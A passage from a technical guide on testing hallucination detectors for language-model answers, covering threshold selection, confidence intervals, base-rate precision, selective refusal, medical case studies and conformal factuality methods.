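A tester can measure this share before building anything else, by collecting 100 answers known to be wrong and drawing ten samples for each question. If all ten samples fall into one cluster for 70 of the questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy can't exceed 0.65. The tester can then read some of those 70 sets. If the samples in a set contain different names, dates or amounts, the judge has merged answers that disagree, and a stricter comparison will help. If the samples agree, the tester needs a source text, a second model, or the answering model's probabilities or internal states.

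## Choosing a threshold and stating the error rates

To use a detector's scores, a tester has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as unreliable. A threshold copied from a paper is a poor guide, because the same value can flag far more or far fewer errors with another model or other questions.

### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

1. Draw a random sample of real user questions and answer them with the settings planned for the product.
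2. Have people grade each answer as right or wrong without seeing its risk score.
3. Split the cases at random into two halves and set one aside.
4. On the other half, calculate the detection rate and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and plot one against the other.
5. Decide how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, and take the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.
6. Apply this threshold, unchanged, to the half set aside, and report the rates found there.

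Suppose the first half contains 80 wrong and 320 right answers, scored by discrete semantic entropy over ten samples. The counts are invented.

| Flag if entropy is at least | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 96 | 75% | 30% | 390 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 64 | 68% | 20% | 295 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 32 | 55% | 10% | 190 |
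| 1.1 | 32 | 16 | 40% | 5% | 120 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 6 | 25% | 2% | 65 |

If the product gives 1,000 answers a day and the reviewers can check 130, the threshold should be 1.1. On the second half, the same threshold might flag 28 of 80 wrong answers and 22 of 320 right ones, for a detection rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The tester should report these figures, even though they are worse than those from the first half, because the tester picked 1.1 for meeting the limit on the first half, and it may have done so partly by luck.

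Even the lowest threshold in the table misses 20 wrong answers, because all their samples agree. A different score may catch some of them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) feeds semantic entropy and a probe's estimate of correctness into a logistic regression, so the tester can set one threshold on the combined score.

### How many labelled cases are enough

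The uncertainty in a detection rate depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains, not how many right ones. The table shows the 95% confidence interval when a test catches 80% of the wrong answers. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula.

| Wrong answers in the sample | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
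| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

About 100 wrong answers are enough for a usable estimate of the detection rate. If only 2% of answers are wrong, finding 100 means grading about 5,000. Grading all the high-scoring answers and a random sample of the low-scoring ones, then weighting each group by its real size, reduces the grading. But if the tester grades 200 of 4,500 low-scoring answers and finds one error, that error counts as about 22 after weighting, so the estimated detection rate is very uncertain. Adding errors from harder questions would fill the sample faster, but those errors may be easier or harder to detect than the ones users will meet.

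Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely requires many right answers. If a test flags 10 of 200 right answers, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If the test flags 80% of wrong answers, and 2% of all answers are wrong, its precision would be 38% at the lower end of that interval and 15% at the upper end. Flagging 50 of 1,000 right answers gives the same observed rate with a narrower interval, 3.8% to 6.5%.

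Perfect results on small samples are especially easy to misread. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used a language model to screen medical answers for safety. In one comparison with clinicians' labels, the screen caught all seven unsafe answers, but by the Wilson method the true detection rate could be as low as 65%. It also flagged 44% of the safe answers, and only 21% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The paper calls the estimate imprecise.

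### Why AUROC doesn't settle the matter

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and be useful for different things. Suppose detector A gives half of the wrong answers higher scores than any right answer, and scores the other half no differently from right answers. Detector B gives half of the right answers lower scores than any wrong answer, and scores the other half no differently from wrong answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

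At a false-alarm rate of 5%, A catches 52.5% of wrong answers and B catches 10%. But B, unlike A, has a threshold that accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones. A tester therefore needs to know each method's detection rate near the false-alarm rate that reviewers can tolerate, since the best method can change with that rate, as it did for Pawar and colleagues.

### When few answers are wrong

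A test can have a high detection rate and still produce mostly false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared tools that look for made-up citations in scientific papers by checking titles, authors and other details, either in databases or by asking a language model. The study doesn't test entailment or consistency checks, but the same arithmetic applies to any test with the same error rates.

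The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 answers, 20 of which are wrong. This 2% base rate is the study's rough estimate for citations in conference papers.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 82% | 5.1% | 16 | 50 | about 1 in 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 | about 1 in 6 |
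| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 18 | 151 | about 1 in 9 |
| GPT-5.1, able to call the rule-based tool | 98% | 47.0% | 20 | 461 | about 1 in 24 |

GPT-5.1 with the tool misses almost no errors, but it flags nearly half of all citations. If each check takes five minutes, reviewers spend about 20 minutes per error found with the rule-based tool and two hours with GPT-5.1. The researchers developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

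The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any answer is wrong, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. For the rule-based tool, this is (20/980) × (0.82/0.051), or about 0.33, or about one right flag for every three false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, 80% of the rule-based tool's flags would be right, compared with 34% of GPT-5.1's.

Some of the false alarms arose because the language models, when given several databases, tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one. *HALLMARK* tested this with a fixed matching rule and three databases. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it gave a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging it only if all three lacked it reduced these rates to 25% and 5%. A tester who checks answers against an incomplete set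 of documents faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed errors.

The measured rates also changed over time and between datasets. The rule-based tool's false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 8.0% on a second set of citations, which would lower its precision from about 1 in 4 to about 1 in 6. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, with the same model name, prompt and settings. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases every month or so is therefore worthwhile when a supplier hosts the model.

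### What to do with a flagged answer

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) lists three responses when confidence falls below a set level: withhold the answer, retrieve a source or send the case to a person. The best choice depends on how serious a missed error would be and how many answers will be flagged.

Refusing to answer takes little extra work and suits cases where the user can easily look elsewhere. But every false alarm then withholds a correct answer, and the user may not know why.

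Retrieving a source makes sense when a consistency test flags an answer and a document probably covers the question. The system can search for a passage, answer again from it and run an entailment check on the new answer. It shouldn't simply generate new answers until one passes. If the test catches a certain kind of wrong answer 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three such answers will pass.

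A human reviewer can resolve cases that neither check can, given enough time to examine them. The reviewer should see the competing answers and any passages the verifier used, as well as the score. Reviewers who see 23 false alarms for every real error will probably start to dismiss flags without reading them. A high false-alarm rate may still be acceptable if a missed error would be very harmful and there are enough reviewers.

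A second automatic check can also reduce the reviewers' work. In *HALLMARK*, the rule-based tool settled 882 of 1,119 citations and passed the other 237 to a language model with database access. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the two checks together caught 99% of the bad citations at a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Sending only the uncertain citations to the language model limited how many false alarms it could add.

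### Refusing the riskiest fifth

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 100 of those errors are among the 200 answers with the highest risk scores. If the system refuses those 200 answers, it gives 700 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. Refusing 200 answers at random would leave accuracy at 80%, while a perfect detector would raise it to 100%.

In this case, the system withholds one right answer for each error it avoids. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the riskiest fifth again contains half of the errors, accuracy rises from 98% to 98.75%, but the system withholds 19 right answers for each error it avoids. Refusing a fixed share of answers is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong.

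### Two medical studies at fixed thresholds

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested refusal on 706 questions about medical images. Two OpenAI models each answered every question 15 times at temperature 1, and the researchers grouped the answers by two-way entailment. They graded a separate answer generated at low temperature. They set entropy thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, about a half and a quarter of the maximum. The entropy is calculated with base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 corresponds to 0.69 nats.

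The paper doesn't give detection and false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from its counts. Medical papers usually call the detection rate sensitivity, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Refuse if entropy exceeds | Questions kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 51.7% | 65.9% | 50% | 90% |
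| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 51.7% | 76.3% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 54.8% | 60.4% | 22% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 54.8% | 68.3% | 50% | 88% |

Two of the paper's overall accuracies don't match its results for the separate image sets, so the table uses the separate results.

The threshold for GPT-4.1 had to be half as high as GPT-4o's to catch the same share of errors. If a hospital moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the threshold at 0.3, sensitivity would fall from 77% to 50%, and the drop in refusals might look like an improvement.

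Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of question, which the overall gain does not show. In one of the two image sets, a quarter of the questions asked about abnormalities, and GPT-4o got only 14% of these right. Abnormality questions made up 114 of the 195 questions refused in that set at the 0.3 threshold. Much of the gain therefore came from removing one very hard category. GPT-4.1 still answered 31 abnormality questions at that threshold and got 28 of them wrong. The overall accuracy of 68% would have badly misled a user who asked mainly about abnormalities.

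The other study, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used a small model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. On 551 acute-care cases, its diagnosis was right 84% of the time. The researchers ran each consultation five times and accepted the half of the cases with the most consistent diagnoses. The diagnosis was right in 98.9% of the accepted cases (95% interval 96.9% to 99.6%).

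A score that needed only one consultation did equally well. The model rated whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its earlier reasoning or diagnosis. Accepting the top-scoring half of the diagnoses and sending the rest to clinicians caught 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses, a sensitivity of 97%. It also sent clinicians 190 of the 463 correct diagnoses, so the specificity was only 59%.

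Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well because many scores were tied, with more than 60% of cases getting either 1.0 or 0.95. The researchers broke these ties at random, so the share of cases they could accept while keeping 98% accuracy varied from 40% to 60%.

Qiu and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether a hospital should accept any cases automatically. The hospital sets the threshold on local cases, then calculates a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy for the accepted cases, which must be at least 95%. With the Wilson method, meeting this requirement takes at least 52 accepted cases if none is wrong, 87 if one is wrong and 147 if three are. If the single-consultation score doesn't meet the requirement, the hospital tries five consultations per case. If that doesn't meet it either, clinicians review every case. This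 happened with a test set covering many specialties, where the model was right 48% of the time.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to long answers by removing doubtful claims:

1. Choose the share of answers, α, that may still contain a false claim.
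2. Have the model answer n labelled questions, split the answers into claims, and give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, note the highest score that any false claim received.
4. Sort these n values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the highest false-claim score in each of nine labelled answers is, in ascending order, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. If a new question comes from the same source as the other nine, the highest false-claim score in its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than 0.60, and the system removes every false claim.

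The probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim is therefore at least 1 − α. This holds for any confidence score, but the method removes more true claims when the score is bad. For α = 0.05, the tester needs at least 19 labelled questions, because with fewer the method has to remove every claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three question sets. Their best practical score for a claim was the number of new samples, out of five, that contained it. On biographies, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers without false claims from about 25% to about 80% and left roughly half of the claims. On Google search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

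The guarantee is an average over questions and over possible sets of labelled cases. When the researchers repeatedly split their data into halves of 25, the measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small. The average can also hide weak areas. If a fifth of the questions are rare, a system could reach 90% by being right on 97.5% of common questions and 60% of rare ones.

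An empty answer counts as correct, so a system can meet the error target by returning only empty answers. This is more likely when the score measures agreement between samples and the model repeats the same errors across them. If 15% of the labelled answers contain a false claim that appears in every sample, those claims get the highest possible score. Meeting a 10% error target would then require removing all claims, unless a second score separates the ones tied at the top.

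The guarantee also fails when the labelled cases don't resemble the new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled cases restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

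The same weakness appears when the method selects evidence instead of claims. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) sets thresholds on an entailment model's scores to select passages. If the search has found passages that support the claim, the selection should include at least one of them, and the same applies separately to passages that contradict it. With 2,000 labelled claims, the selections did this at close to the target rate on similar data, but fell up to 12.7 points short on a different set of claims. The guarantee covers only the selection of evidence, so even when it holds, the system can still reach the wrong verdict about the claim.

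Changing a model's settings after calibration can make a conformal method miss its target. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), the worst mismatch between the calibrated and deployed setups left the smallest of three models about 10 points below a 70% target, while the two larger models stayed within one point of it. A tester who uses a conformal method should keep grading a small random sample of live answers, including ones the system accepted, and reset the threshold if the error rate rises above the promised level.

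### What a report of such a test should state

- The answering model and its version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the dates of the runs.
- The entailment model or other judge, the rule for matching answers, and the exact score formula, including the base of the logarithm.
- Where the questions came from, how many answers were right and wrong, and how the graders treated refusals and ambiguous questions.
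- Who graded the answers and how often two graders disagreed.
- The threshold, how the tester chose it, and whether the reported rates come from cases that played no part in that choice.
- The detection rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals.
- The precision at the base rate expected in use, and at a lower and a higher one.
- The share of answers the system withholds or empties, and the accuracy of the rest.
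- The same figures for each important kind of question, language or user group.
- The share of wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, for a consistency test, or the share of rejected claims for which the search had missed the evidence, for an entailment check.
- The result of a cheap alternative on the same cases, such as answer length or token probability.
- What happens to flagged answers, what each check costs, and which changes to the model, the documents or the questions will require a new test.
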